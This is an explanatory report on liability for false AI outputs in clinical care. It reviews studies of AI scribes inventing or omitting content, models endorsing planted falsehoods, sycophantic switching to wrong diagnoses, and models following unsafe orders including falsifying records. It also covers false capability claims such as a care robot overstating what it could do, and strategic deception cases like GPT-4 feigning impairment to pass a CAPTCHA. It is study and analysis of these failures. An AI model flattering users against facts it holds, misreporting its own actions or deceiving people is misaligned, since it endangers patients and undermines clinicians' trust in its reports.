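# Liability for fabricated and knowingly false AI outputs in clinical care

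## What are fabricated and knowingly false outputs, and how do they arise in clinical care?

Language models generate text by predicting what is likely to come next. Doctors, hospitals and patients now use them for medical work, and some of the text the models produce is false. A *fabricated output* (or confabulation) is a false statement that a model produces to fill a gap, when neither its input nor its training gave it the true answer. A *knowingly false output* is a false statement that contradicts information the model demonstrably held when it produced the statement. "Knowingly" describes how the system functions and implies nothing about consciousness. The two kinds of output can be worded identically. The law has long treated a person's honest mistake more leniently than a known falsehood. It is much less clear whether that distinction can apply to software.

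False outputs reach patients through products such as AI scribes and clinical decision support. An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. If the clinician signs a draft that contains a false line, the next doctor will read that line as something a colleague established. Clinical decision support gives clinicians information or recommendations about a patient's diagnosis or treatment. *The Clinicians’ Guide to Large Language Models* (Roustan and Bastardot, 2025) warns that a model may attribute a finding to the wrong disease, overstate how accurate a diagnostic test is, or give a different answer when the clinician repeats the same query. In intensive care, where summarising large volumes of text is an obvious use, *A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models* warns that relying on outputs without checking them can have clinical and medicolegal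 consequences.

When patients consult a chatbot directly, no clinician reviews its answers before they read them. Models now score almost perfectly on medical licensing exams, but they may not perform as well when a worried person uses them at home. To test this, Bean, Payne and colleagues ran a randomized study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, in which 1,298 members of the public worked through ten medical scenarios.

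In a hypothetical case, software drafts a discharge note that contains the line "no known drug allergies". A doctor relies on it and gives the patient amoxicillin, a penicillin. The patient is allergic to penicillin and goes into anaphylaxis, a sudden and life-threatening reaction. The false line could have got into the note in several different ways.

### Why a model fabricates

Developers build a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) from an enormous body of text. In post-training, developers adjust it to follow instructions and give useful answers. Roustan and Bastardot point out that factual accuracy is not the goal of the prediction step, but a by-product when the most likely continuation is also true. Models in common use base each token on all the text in their input, although the guide by Roustan and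 Bastardot wrongly says they use only the previous token. This matters for the allergy case because the patient's record can shape every word of the note if the hospital's system feeds it to the model.

Errors in the training text explain some false outputs. Perfect text would not cure the problem, though, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, proved. Their argument turns generation into a sorting task. Imagine a test that mixes true statements from the training data half and half with random plausible errors, and ask which are valid. Any language model can double as a sorter: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a fixed threshold. The proof then ties the model's rate of false outputs to its mistakes as a sorter:

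error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, |E| is the number of possible errors, and δ measures how poorly the model's probabilities match real frequencies around the threshold. Pretraining tends to make δ small, and |V|/|E| is small whenever there are many ways to be wrong (a birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones). So where a pretrained model cannot distinguish true statements from false ones, it will generate falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues also show, in a simplified setting, that the fabrication rate should be at least the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. It will rarely get a country's capital wrong, because capitals appear often in the training data.

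A patient's allergy history is an extreme case of such a one-off fact. It should not appear anywhere in the training data, so the model can get it only from the record. But "No known drug allergies" is a stock phrase in discharge notes, and a very plausible continuation when the record contains no allergy information.

Post-training ought to teach the model to admit when it doesn't know something. Kalai and colleagues argue that the field's scoring methods discourage this. Most benchmarks award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) reviewed ten popular benchmarks in the earlier preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. Suppose a model's best guess has a 60% chance of being right. Under this scoring, guessing earns 0.6 points on average and abstaining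 earns zero. If a wrong answer lost nine points, the same guess would average 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3, and abstaining would score better unless the model were more than 90% sure.

The effect appears in real rankings. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly everything and got more than three quarters wrong, yet its accuracy was slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made far fewer errors. Kalai and colleagues also had four frontier models generate two answers to each question and abstain if they disagreed. This reduced both errors and accuracy, so developers concerned with their models' rankings have a reason not to use it. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that human raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, so training can reward a plausible invention more than an admission of ignorance.

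A language model that may decline to answer can avoid falsehoods, but it will be less useful. Kalai and colleagues argue that a non-hallucinating system is easy to build, since it could answer what it can from a database and a calculator and say "I don't know" to everything else. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the proof counts an abstention as a failure to match the truth. How much usefulness a vendor should give up to avoid falsehoods is a question of design, and courts can judge the vendor's choice.

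### Why a model contradicts what it holds

Post-training usually includes reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters see pairs of answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to score answers the way the raters would. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers that score well. If raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the reward model learns to score those answers higher, and the training can amplify this bias. The result is *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with the user or comply with a request even when doing so makes the answer less accurate.

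Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when the enlargement happens. In the standard setup, the adjusted model gives an answer y to a prompt x with probability proportional to

π(y | x) × exp(β · r(x, y))

where π is the model before adjustment, r is the learned reward and β is how hard the developer optimises. Agreement with a user's false belief increases exactly when, across the answers the original model would give, agreement correlates with that exponential weight. Under light optimisation the condition becomes simple. Compare the average reward of answers that endorse the mistake with the average reward of answers that correct it; if endorsing scores higher, sycophancy grows.

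In a hypothetical example, the original model agrees with a doctor's mistaken remark 30% of the time, the reward for agreeing is one point higher than for correcting, and β is 1. The adjusted model then agrees about 54% of the time. If the original rate is 1%, it rises only to 2.7%. The adjustment therefore has much more effect on a model that wavers than on one that answers the same way whatever the user believes. In their experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that such reward gaps were common and that behaviour drifted in every configuration they considered.

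In independent work, Sharma and colleagues analysed existing preference data and found that raters are more likely to prefer responses that match the user's views, a result that *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) builds on. They also found sycophancy in five production assistants across four tasks. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* gives a clinical example in which a patient asks a chatbot whether touching a door handle could have given them HIV. The chatbot may go along with the fear and list improbable scenarios in soothing language, whereas a therapist would work to disconfirm the fear.

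*When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models would contradict information they held, which the evidence so far has not shown. The researchers chose 50 drugs that have one brand name and one generic name, and asked five models for text that treated the two names as different medicines, such as an explanation of why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol. The team's earlier work had shown that all five models could match such names almost perfectly, yet GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied with all 50 requests. When the researchers told the models that they could refuse and prompted them to recall the facts first, GPT-4 and GPT-4o rejected 47 of the 50 requests and identified the two names as the same drug.

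The information was evidently available to the models, but it did not determine their output under the default prompt. These models are now old, and their compliance rates are a poor guide to current products. The design has held up better. It first establishes what a model can state correctly, then tests whether a leading request makes it state the opposite.

Chen and colleagues use "sycophancy" only for cases like this, where the model demonstrably has the correct information. Shapira and colleagues use it for any agreement with a user's false belief. Under this broader definition, a sycophantic output is not necessarily knowingly false, because a model that lacks the answer may guess in agreement with the user.

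### From honest error to strategic deception

In milder cases, a model repeats someone else's mistake, as a clerk would when copying an incorrect chart. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a study in which researchers tested nine leading models with more than a million prompts. They found that the models could repeat false medical claims as true when the claims appeared in realistic hospital notes or social-media discussions.

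A fabricated output is a falsehood that no source supplied. Fabrication is hard to separate from indifference to truth, which means asserting something without regard to whether it is true. Larger models carry usable internal signals of their own uncertainty, at least on multiple-choice and true/false questions, so a model may assert an answer flatly even when those signals indicate that it is close to a guess. Such an assertion looks more like what lawyers call recklessness than like an innocent gap in knowledge.

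Sycophantic falsehoods come next, followed by false capability claims, which are outputs that falsely state that the model did or can do something. *Deception in clinical large language models* (Reddy, Zhu, Khan and colleagues, *Lancet Digital Health*, 2026) discusses a care robot in nursing facilities. Its ChatGPT-based software falsely told users that it could remind them to take their medicines, and urged them to let it manage their schedules. It maintained the claim when asked about high-risk drug interactions.

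A model's claims about what it can do or has done are hard to place on any scale of knowledge. Training text contains many statements by people that they have checked something, so "I have checked the pharmacy record" can be plain fabrication. But when a model can use outside tools, its input normally includes a list of those tools and a trace of the calls it has made. If the model claims a call that is not in the trace, the claim contradicts information in its input.

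*From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classifies misleading outputs by how goal-directed the underlying process was, by what the output misrepresents (facts, certainty, reasoning, sources, abilities and so on) and by mechanism. Strategic deception is the most goal-directed category. It requires functional evidence that the system pursues an objective, represents that misleading the recipient would advance that objective, and selects the output on that basis.

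Shi and colleagues illustrate the first dimension with a model that tells a user a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. The model may have lacked accurate information and filled the gap with a plausible claim. It may have had access to mixed or negative evidence but agreed with the user's apparent belief because training had rewarded agreement. Or it may have had an objective that the false belief served, such as keeping the user engaged. Shi and colleagues class the first two cases as behavioural deception and only the third as strategic deception.

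On this account, the difference depends on which explanation of the output has the best support, so a transcript alone cannot settle it. Sycophancy is its example of a boundary case. Most sycophancy is plausibly a side effect of training, but a model that represented agreement as a way to get good ratings could agree for that reason, and an observer would see the same words in either case.

The taxonomy classes both fabricated statements and knowingly false, sycophantic ones as behavioural, although only the sycophantic ones contradict something the model held. This grouping is inconvenient for legal purposes because fraud rules depend on knowledge, and a system can contradict what it holds without any strategy. The strategic cases that Shi and colleagues list are remote from medicine. They include an AI that betrayed its allies in the board game Diplomacy, a simulated trading desk, and a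 test in which GPT-4 claimed a vision impairment to get help with a CAPTCHA. Reddy and colleagues found little clinical literature on AI deception and no figures for its prevalence in health care.

The taxonomy's account of mechanism is more immediately useful. An output can mislead by asserting something false, omitting something relevant, or stating something true in a misleading way. All 50 benchmarks that Shi and colleagues surveyed test for false content, but nine test for omission and three touch on misleading truths. A discharge note with no allergy line might do the same harm as one with a false allergy line, and few existing tests would check for the omission.

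### The dispute over terms, and whether a model can lie

Most of this literature uses the word "hallucination", which in medicine means a sensory experience without an external stimulus. In August 2023 the psychiatrist Joseph Thornton argued in a letter to *JAMA Internal Medicine* that "confabulation" fits better and avoids stigmatising people who do hallucinate. Teva Brender, the internist whose article had prompted the letter, agreed to drop "hallucination" but had doubts about the replacement. Brender replied that confabulating means producing a false memory without intending to deceive, and that talking about intention already implies that the software has aims.

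Researchers still do not agree on how to use the terms "hallucination" and "confabulation." *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* treats confabulation as one kind of hallucination, in which a model without the necessary knowledge gives arbitrary or incompatible answers when asked the same question repeatedly. Kalai and colleagues, for example, repeated a question about a birthday to one model and got three different wrong dates. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a scoping review of 21 sources, did not pool their results, partly because the sources defined hallucination differently.

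"Deception" is also used inconsistently. Reddy and colleagues contrast it with hallucination, while Shi and colleagues treat hallucination as the standard example of behavioural deception. In ordinary speech the word has a narrower meaning than either. It means causing someone to believe something false as a means to some end, which can be done with true statements too.

A more serious objection than those about vocabulary is that a model cannot lie because it has no beliefs or intentions. A liar believes the statement is false and, on most accounts, intends to mislead. Shi and colleagues, who describe their aim as operational rather than philosophical, avoid this objection by defining deception as output that systematically causes or sustains false beliefs in its recipients. The drawback is that this definition is broad enough to count an invented citation as deception even if nothing in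 the system registered that it was invented.

The objection may well be right about lying, but it does less to undermine the functional distinction between fabricated and knowingly false outputs. An investigator can check the files to see whether the patient's record listed a penicillin allergy and whether that record was in the model's input. A researcher can also test whether the model answers a neutral question correctly. Neither check requires a view on machine minds. The two kinds of output also need different repairs, since supplying the missing record helps a model that lacked it but not a model that had the record and overrode it.

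It is hard to establish that a model "held" a fact. A model may produce a fact under one prompt and fail to produce it under another, and a correct refusal does not prove that it used the fact. When Chen and colleagues gave the small model Llama3-8B permission to refuse and a cue to recall the facts, it rejected 33 of 50 false drug requests outright without giving the correct reason. It is easier to show that information was in a model's input than in its training, but someone must still show that the input affected the model's processing.

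### The allergy case in four variants

In every variant the discharge note contains the line "no known drug allergies", the patient receives amoxicillin, and anaphylaxis follows.

- Variant A: the record contained nothing about allergies, and the model invented the line. This is a fabricated output.
- Variant B: the record listed a penicillin allergy and the model had that record as input. The doctor suggested that the patient had no allergies, and the model produced a line that agreed. This is a sycophantic falsehood and a knowingly false output. (Had the software's only task been to transcribe the doctor's words, the mistake would be the doctor's.)
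- Variant C: the model's output stated that it had checked the pharmacy records, which it had no means of reaching. This is a false capability claim, and it gave the doctor a reason to skip the check.
- Variant D: the vendor's own tests had shown the fault before the product went on sale. Here people at a company had the knowledge, whatever the model held, so D can accompany any of the other three.

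Four bodies of law might apply to the patient's injury, which is the same throughout. Malpractice law compensates patients whom clinicians injure by falling below the standard of care, the care a reasonably competent clinician would give in the circumstances. Product liability holds manufacturers and sellers liable for injuries that defective products cause. The law of misrepresentation protects people who rely on false statements, with remedies that depend on whether whoever made the statement was innocent, careless or fraudulent. Medical device regulation controls which products companies may market for medical purposes, what evidence they need first, and what they must report and correct afterwards.

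## How often does clinical AI produce each kind of error?

Nobody has counted how often the four variants of the allergy case occur in real care, and Reddy and colleagues found no prevalence figures for deception either. Most existing measurements come from tests rather than clinical use. They give a fair idea of how often models invent things, but a much poorer idea of how often models contradict information they hold, because few researchers first check what a model can state correctly.

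### Inventions and omissions in draft notes

In July and August 2024, 31 doctors at the University of California, Davis, volunteered to try an AI scribe in their clinics. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports that the doctors checked 356 of the 7,545 draft notes. They found made-up content that nobody had discussed during the visit in 41 of the checked notes (11.5%), and omissions of something the doctor would have written in 64 (18%). They also rated how much harm each error could do if it stayed in the note. Nine notes contained made-up content rated four or five out of five, and seven contained an omission rated that high. Errors rated four included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan, and a false statement that the patient had diabetes.

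These doctors were early adopters grading their own visits from memory, usually on the same day. A doctor who had forgotten a remark would have marked a true line as invented, and one who skimmed would have missed a plausible invention, so the real rate could be higher or lower. How many errors reached the medical record is also unclear. In the vendor's editing data for 960 notes, doctors had left 143 (14.9%) unchanged.

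Some published rates look much lower because they count sentences instead of notes. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had 50 doctors check 450 notes that a language model had written from transcripts of primary-care consultations. The doctors found that 1.47% of the sentences lacked support in the transcript. The notes averaged 29 sentences, so that is about four unsupported sentences in every ten notes. Of the unsupported sentences, 44% could have changed the patient's diagnosis or treatment, and 30% were negations, which would presumably include a false "no known drug allergies".

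The rate also depends heavily on the instructions the model receives. Asgari and colleagues tried 18 set-ups with 25 notes each. In one comparison, a rewritten prompt cut serious inventions from four to one and serious omissions from 24 to ten. When they had the model extract the facts from the transcript before writing the note, serious inventions rose to 25. The rewritten prompt required the model to document whether the patient had drug allergies, and also told it what to write if the transcript didn't mention something. A vendor that required an allergy line but gave the model no way to record that the transcript didn't mention allergies would make variant A more likely.

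Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026) reported that testers ran two simulated consultations through 20 AI scribes that the province had approved for purchase. According to Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026), nine scribes invented content, such as a referral for therapy or an order for blood tests that nobody had mentioned, and 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026) gives the hallucination figure as 45%, but this is the share of scribes that invented something in a very short test, not a rate per note. It also describes software in use up to summer 2025. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) recommends that scribes make doctors confirm they have reviewed each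 note. The province's purchasing agency agreed to find out whether vendors could do this.

Some evidence suggests that fabrications are becoming rarer while omissions persist. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* cites a 2026 evaluation by Grolleau and colleagues of 100 clinical summaries generated by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two contained a hallucination and 25 had omissions. These results are only loosely comparable with those for scribes, because summarising a written record may be easier than following a conversation. Because omissions are not false statements, a vendor could nearly eliminate fabrication without fixing them.

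One test produced almost the same error as the allergy case. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a scribe that processed video as well as sound got 46 of 2,160 data points (2%) wrong in simulated medication histories. One of the 46 was an allergy to prawns, which the scribe recorded as no known allergies. An investigator could show from the recording that the input included the allergy. The output would be knowingly false only if the software registered the allergy and still wrote the opposite, and the error count is not enough to tell whether it did that or missed the allergy.

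### What models do with a planted falsehood

Fabrication rates can be far higher when researchers put something false into the question. The 2025 study *Multi model assurance analysis* tested six models on 300 medical queries that each contained one invented detail. HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info* gives two examples, a laboratory test called "serum neurostatin" and a symptom called "cardiac spiral sign". The models elaborated on the false detail in 50% to 82% of their answers, depending on the model and the prompt. A prompt designed to reduce hallucinations lowered the average from 66% to 44%, and GPT-4o's rate from 53% to 23%.

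It is hard to tell which kind of error this is. A confident account of "serum neurostatin" is a fabricated output if the model has no information about whether the test exists. But if the same model would say, when asked directly, that there is no such test, the account contradicts information the model had. The published rates measure only whether the model elaborated, so they could include both kinds of error.

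The more recent *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* (Allaf and Ozcan, 2026) suggests that the severity of hallucinations matters more than their overall rate. In May and June 2026, Allaf and Ozcan put 100 orthodontic questions to five models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and the much older GPT-4o. They built 45 of the questions around something that does not exist, such as a fictitious bracket system. Of the 500 answers, 449 (89.8%) contained a hallucination, but many of the hallucinations were references that an automated search could not confirm. Only 65 answers (13%) contained something that could have altered a patient's treatment.

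The models also differed less on serious errors. The share of answers containing any hallucination ranged from 73% to 100% across models, while the share containing one that could affect treatment ranged from 10% to 16%. Allaf and Ozcan set their own line between serious and minor errors, and their coding rules largely confined serious errors to the trick questions. Even if all 65 answers with serious errors were to trick questions, they would make up 29% of the answers to those questions. Invented references, even in nine answers out of ten, are a nuisance to anyone who checks them, but an invented treatment protocol is much more likely to lead to an injury.

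Hallucination rates are lower on ordinary exam questions. *Performance and Hallucination Analysis of Large Language Models on European Anesthesiology Examinations* (Andrei, Giet and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 in October 2025. The models averaged 86% to 94% of the marks. Two examiners reviewed the imperfect answers to 319 of the questions and found hallucinations on 11% to 20% of those questions, depending on the model and the exam. They counted misread questions separately, but if the model seemed to have understood the question, they classed any wrong medical statement as a hallucination. A mistake about pharmacology would therefore count the same as an invented fact.

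A falsehood can also come from the patient's file. In the Mount Sinai misinformation study, researchers inserted a single false recommendation into real discharge notes and also wrote 300 simulated cases. HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation* reports that the study used 20 models and more than 3.4 million prompts, well above the figures in Mount Sinai's announcement. The models endorsed neutrally worded false content in 31.7% of cases, according to *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* (Geduk, Çapar and Hasırcı, 2026). Eyal Klang, a senior author of the study, said in Mount Sinai's announcement that how a claim is written affects these models more than whether it is correct. A model that repeats a false line from a chart may have had no information contradicting it, so the 31.7% rate does not measure knowing falsehood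 either.

### Correct answers that give way

The brand-name experiment by Chen and colleagues has the missing control, since all five models could match the drugs' names. The researchers asked for a persuasive letter telling people that a brand-name drug had new side effects and that they should take the generic version instead. The three GPT models never refused, and Llama3-8B wrote the letter for 47 of the 50 drugs. Llama3-70B refused most often, but only 21 times.

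Permission to refuse sharply increased refusals in some models, to 32 of the requests for GPT-4 and 31 for GPT-4o, but the Llama models hardly changed. Adding the cue to recall the facts raised refusals in other models too, to 46 for Llama3-70B and 31 for GPT-4o-mini.

The researchers then trained the two smaller models further (fine-tuning) on 300 examples of good refusals and tested them on cancer drugs that were not in the examples. GPT-4o-mini had refused 12 of 100 such requests before the training and refused all 100 afterwards, giving the correct reason in 79. Llama3-8B went from 30 refusals to 99. Scores on general and medical benchmarks barely changed. But after the training, GPT-4o-mini also refused five of 20 legitimate requests and Llama3-8B refused eight, which are high rates for a product meant to be useful to doctors.

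A brand-name drug can have a contaminated batch when its generic equivalent does not, so the request is less absurd than it looks. Ten of the 20 legitimate requests came from real drug recalls. The letters about equivalent drugs are still knowingly false in the functional sense, but the model's compliance is not evidence that it had any aim beyond completing the task.

Geduk and colleagues tested newer models with an error closer to the kind doctors ordinarily make. In March 2026 they asked five models for the most likely diagnosis in 200 dental and facial radiology cases. They asked once with no hint, once with a sentence suggesting a particular wrong diagnosis, and once with a sentence attributing that wrong diagnosis to a specialist. Each query ran in a fresh session. The percentages in the table are adjusted estimates of how often a model that had been right without a hint switched to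 the suggested wrong answer.

| Model | Correct with no hint (of 200) | Switched after a plain suggestion | Switched after a specialist's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 115 | 25.8% | 52.1% |
| Gemini 3 | 130 | 19.4% | 51.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 107 | 27.5% | 40.9% |
| Grok 4 | 117 | 14.3% | 33.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 119 | 12.3% | 28.3% |

This is the closest thing to a measured rate for variant B, in which a doctor's mistaken remark overrides the record. But the switches can't all be treated as knowingly false outputs. The models were initially right on only 54% to 65% of the cases, and Geduk and colleagues asked each question once, so some of the correct answers may have been lucky guesses. A specialist's opinion is also evidence, and a junior doctor who deferred to it would be wrong but not dishonest. The researchers worked in Turkish and left the models' extended reasoning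 modes off, and either choice could have affected the rates.

Geduk and colleagues separately counted cases where the model was already wrong and switched to a different wrong answer suggested in the prompt. This happened 37% to 66% of the time when the suggestion was presented as a specialist's opinion. These answers are sycophantic in the broad sense, but the model had shown no sign of having the correct answer. A doctor would struggle to spot either kind of switch from the model's tone. Average accuracy fell from 58.8% to 35.5% when the prompt included the specialist's opinion, while stated confidence fell only from 89.6% to 76.7%.

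Other estimates of sycophancy vary widely. Geduk and colleagues cite a rate of 7.1% from a test of five frontier models on clinical scenarios, and a rate of 58% from a mix of medical and mathematical tasks. They attribute most of the variation to differences in method, such as whether the user pushes back once or repeatedly.

An emotional patient seems to influence the models less than a confident specialist does. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* (Narayan, Mariajoseph and colleagues, 2026) used 67 real cases of unruptured brain aneurysm and varied who was speaking and how anxious they were. It tested ChatGPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, with reasoning modes on where available, and took the majority answer from five runs. When a model gave a definite recommendation both times, it gave the same one in 78% to 97% of cases. When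 the patient expressed anxiety, 18 recommendations moved away from the hospital specialists' decision and ten moved towards it. Choosing whether to treat or watch such an aneurysm is a close judgement, so even a recommendation that moved away from the specialists' decision is not a false statement.

The largest of these experiments, *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2026), tested how often 20 models followed unsafe orders. In about 10.1 million runs, the models chose between safe and unsafe actions. The unsafe actions included ignoring an allergy alert, prescribing opioids without an assessment and falsifying documentation. The models chose an unsafe action in 11.7% of runs overall. The rate was 46.6% in cases built from real discharge instructions, where the prompt asked the model to disregard the previous day's plan. In those cases, it was 24.5%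 when the prompt also included a short reminder to verify or escalate anything unsafe.

Despite the preprint's title, models chose unsafe actions almost as often without an order from a superior as with one. Without the reminder, they did so in 14.3% of runs under a neutral prompt and 16.0% when a superior gave the order. (The preprint's totals are slightly inconsistent, since its average of 16.6% for all runs without the reminder is higher than its rate for any single condition.) Omar and colleagues did not test clinicians on the same cases, so there is no human rate for comparison.

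The main results also cannot show how often models produce knowingly false outputs, because they pool falsifying a record with other unsafe acts, some of which involve no false statement. A model that agrees to skip a blood test, for example, has made a bad decision, possibly against information in its input, but it has not told anyone anything untrue.

### Advice that patients receive directly

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health feature for consumers, in January 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) gave it 60 written cases in 16 versions each and asked how urgently the patient needed care. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%), it recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours when the patient needed to go straight to the emergency department. Recommending less urgent care than a patient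 needs is called under-triage.

The 52% comes from two conditions. The model under-triaged the patient in 28 of 32 responses about a severe asthma attack and five of 32 about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. In a supplementary test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection, it missed no emergencies in 128 responses. The model also had to choose one of four levels of urgency, whereas in a normal conversation it might have told the patient what to watch for and when to go to hospital.

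Under-triage need not involve a fabricated or knowingly false output. In the asthma case, the model identified the patient's raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of poor ventilation, but concluded that the findings did not prove immediate respiratory failure. Both statements could be true, and the model erred in how it weighed them. The output would be knowingly false if the model had internally classed the case as an emergency and told the patient otherwise, but the explanations that Ramaswamy and colleagues quote give no sign of this.

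The same is true of some other failures in the test. When a relative or friend played down the symptoms, the recommendation shifted in 13.3% of borderline cases, up from 3.3%, though the reviewing doctors considered nearly all of the answers acceptable. A banner offering crisis support appeared in all 16 responses to a patient who had thought about taking a lot of pills, but in none of the 16 once the researchers added normal laboratory results to the case, an omission that can do serious harm even though it involves no false statement.

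Newer general-purpose models have done better on different cases from those in the ChatGPT Health test. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in four of 50 responses to high-risk respiratory scenarios, Gemini 3.5 Flash in eight and Grok 4.1 in eleven. Because the cases differ, the lower rates do not prove that the asthma problem has been fixed.

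All of these tests give the model a clear written case, which real patients rarely provide. In a randomized study by Bean and colleagues, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average when given the full scenarios. People who used the same models to work through the scenarios named one less than 34.5% of the time, which was worse than a control group who could use a search engine or any other method they liked. They were no better than the control group at choosing what to do next.

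Much of the gap arose in the conversations between users and models. Bean and colleagues read 30 of these conversations and found that in 16 the user's first message left out information the model needed. Across the study, the models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, but only 34% of the conditions they suggested were correct, and users often failed to pick out the right one. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The three models are now out of date, and the participants were working from a script, not actually ill, so the exact rates are a poor guide to what happens when patients consult current products.

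## Does a clinician's liability depend on the kind of error the AI made?

A patient who sues a doctor over a false AI output must prove, like any other malpractice plaintiff, that the doctor owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused them harm. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, describe this framework as common to the US and Germany. The two countries differ mainly in who judges the doctor. American jurors usually decide after hearing experts hired by each side, while German courts give great weight to a court-appointed expert.

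None of these elements refers to what the software held. In the allergy case, duty and harm would hardly be in dispute. Hall explains in *Adaptation of Tort Law to Modern Health Care Delivery* that the duty begins when a doctor undertakes a patient's care, and anaphylaxis is plainly a harm. The parties would argue about breach and causation. To prove breach, Mello and Guha (2024) write in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, the patient must show that the decision to follow the software, or to depart from it, was unreasonable.

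Suppose two doctors make the same checks and sign identical discharge notes, each with the same false statement about the patient's allergies. One doctor's software had no allergy information and invented the statement. The other's had the correct information in its input and contradicted it. If neither doctor could tell which had happened, it is hard to see how only one of them could have been careless. The kind of error can affect liability only by changing what the doctor saw, did or should have known.

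The few decided cases fit this view. Mello and Guha reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries from AI and other software, some of them outside medicine. The courts did not appear to distinguish AI from ordinary software, let alone one kind of AI error from another. In *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* (2023), doctors followed a heart-screening program that had classified a young adult as "normal" despite a family history of congenital heart defects. The patient died within weeks. The court let the claim against the doctors go to trial on the allegation that they should have scrutinised the result or reached the right answer themselves, a theory that does not depend on why the program was wrong.

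### Usual practice and reasonable care

Whether a doctor's reliance on AI was unreasonable depends on the standard the court applies. US courts have traditionally used custom, meaning what other doctors in the field usually do. Peters (2024) points out in *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care* that only professionals have had the privilege of setting their own legal standard.

In May 2024 the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, approved a restatement of malpractice law that moves away from custom. A restatement summarises the common law and sometimes recommends how it should change. Restatements don't bind courts, but courts often cite them. The institute's announcement, *Torts* (2024), lists 15 sections, from the treatment relationship to informed consent and the duties of medical institutions.

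According to the Healthcare Perspectives Blog, Section 5 defines reasonable care as "the care, skill, and knowledge regarded as competent among similar medical providers" in similar circumstances. Custom remains relevant under this test. It has "informed, but not determined" the standard, according to UNLV's *The Custom-Based Standard of Care*. *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (Aaron, Robertson and King, 2025) explains that jurors can sometimes override a customary practice that falls short of contemporary standards.

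The best-known precedent for overriding custom is *Helling v. Carey*, which the Washington State Supreme Court decided in 1974. A 32-year-old woman had gone blind from glaucoma. Eye specialists did not routinely screen patients under 40, because the risk at that age was only one in 25,000, yet the court found the doctor negligent for not testing. The restatement does not go as far, and its commentary calls the decision anomalous. The restatement may also take time to affect how courts decide cases. Peters has estimated that about 40% of states use reasonable-care language, and Aaron and colleagues expect many courts to keep relying heavily on prevailing practice for now.

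The difference could matter a great deal for AI drafts. If most doctors in a specialty came to sign them after a quick skim, a doctor who skimmed would have a good defence under a strict custom rule. Under section 5, the patient's expert could still testify that competent doctors consider a skim inadequate for a line about a drug allergy, even if most of them skim in practice.

Guidelines on checking AI output would help doctors more than patients. Under Section 6, a doctor can use compliance with an authoritative guideline as evidence of reasonable care, although a jury may still find a breach. Under the commentary, a patient cannot use the guideline to establish that a doctor who ignored it was negligent. The patient would still need a qualified expert, unless the breach was obvious from common knowledge or the doctor admitted it.

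### Where the kind of error comes in

Some errors are easier to catch than others. Mello and Guha treat the chance of catching an error in time as one of four factors in a hospital's legal risk, and say it depends partly on how much time people have and how much they can see of how the tool works. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper by Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues (2026) for a US surgical society, warns that users may struggle to detect fabricated content. It gives the example of a summary that invents a history of irregular heartbeat for a patient with a healthy heart; the wording of such a sentence would not reveal the error.

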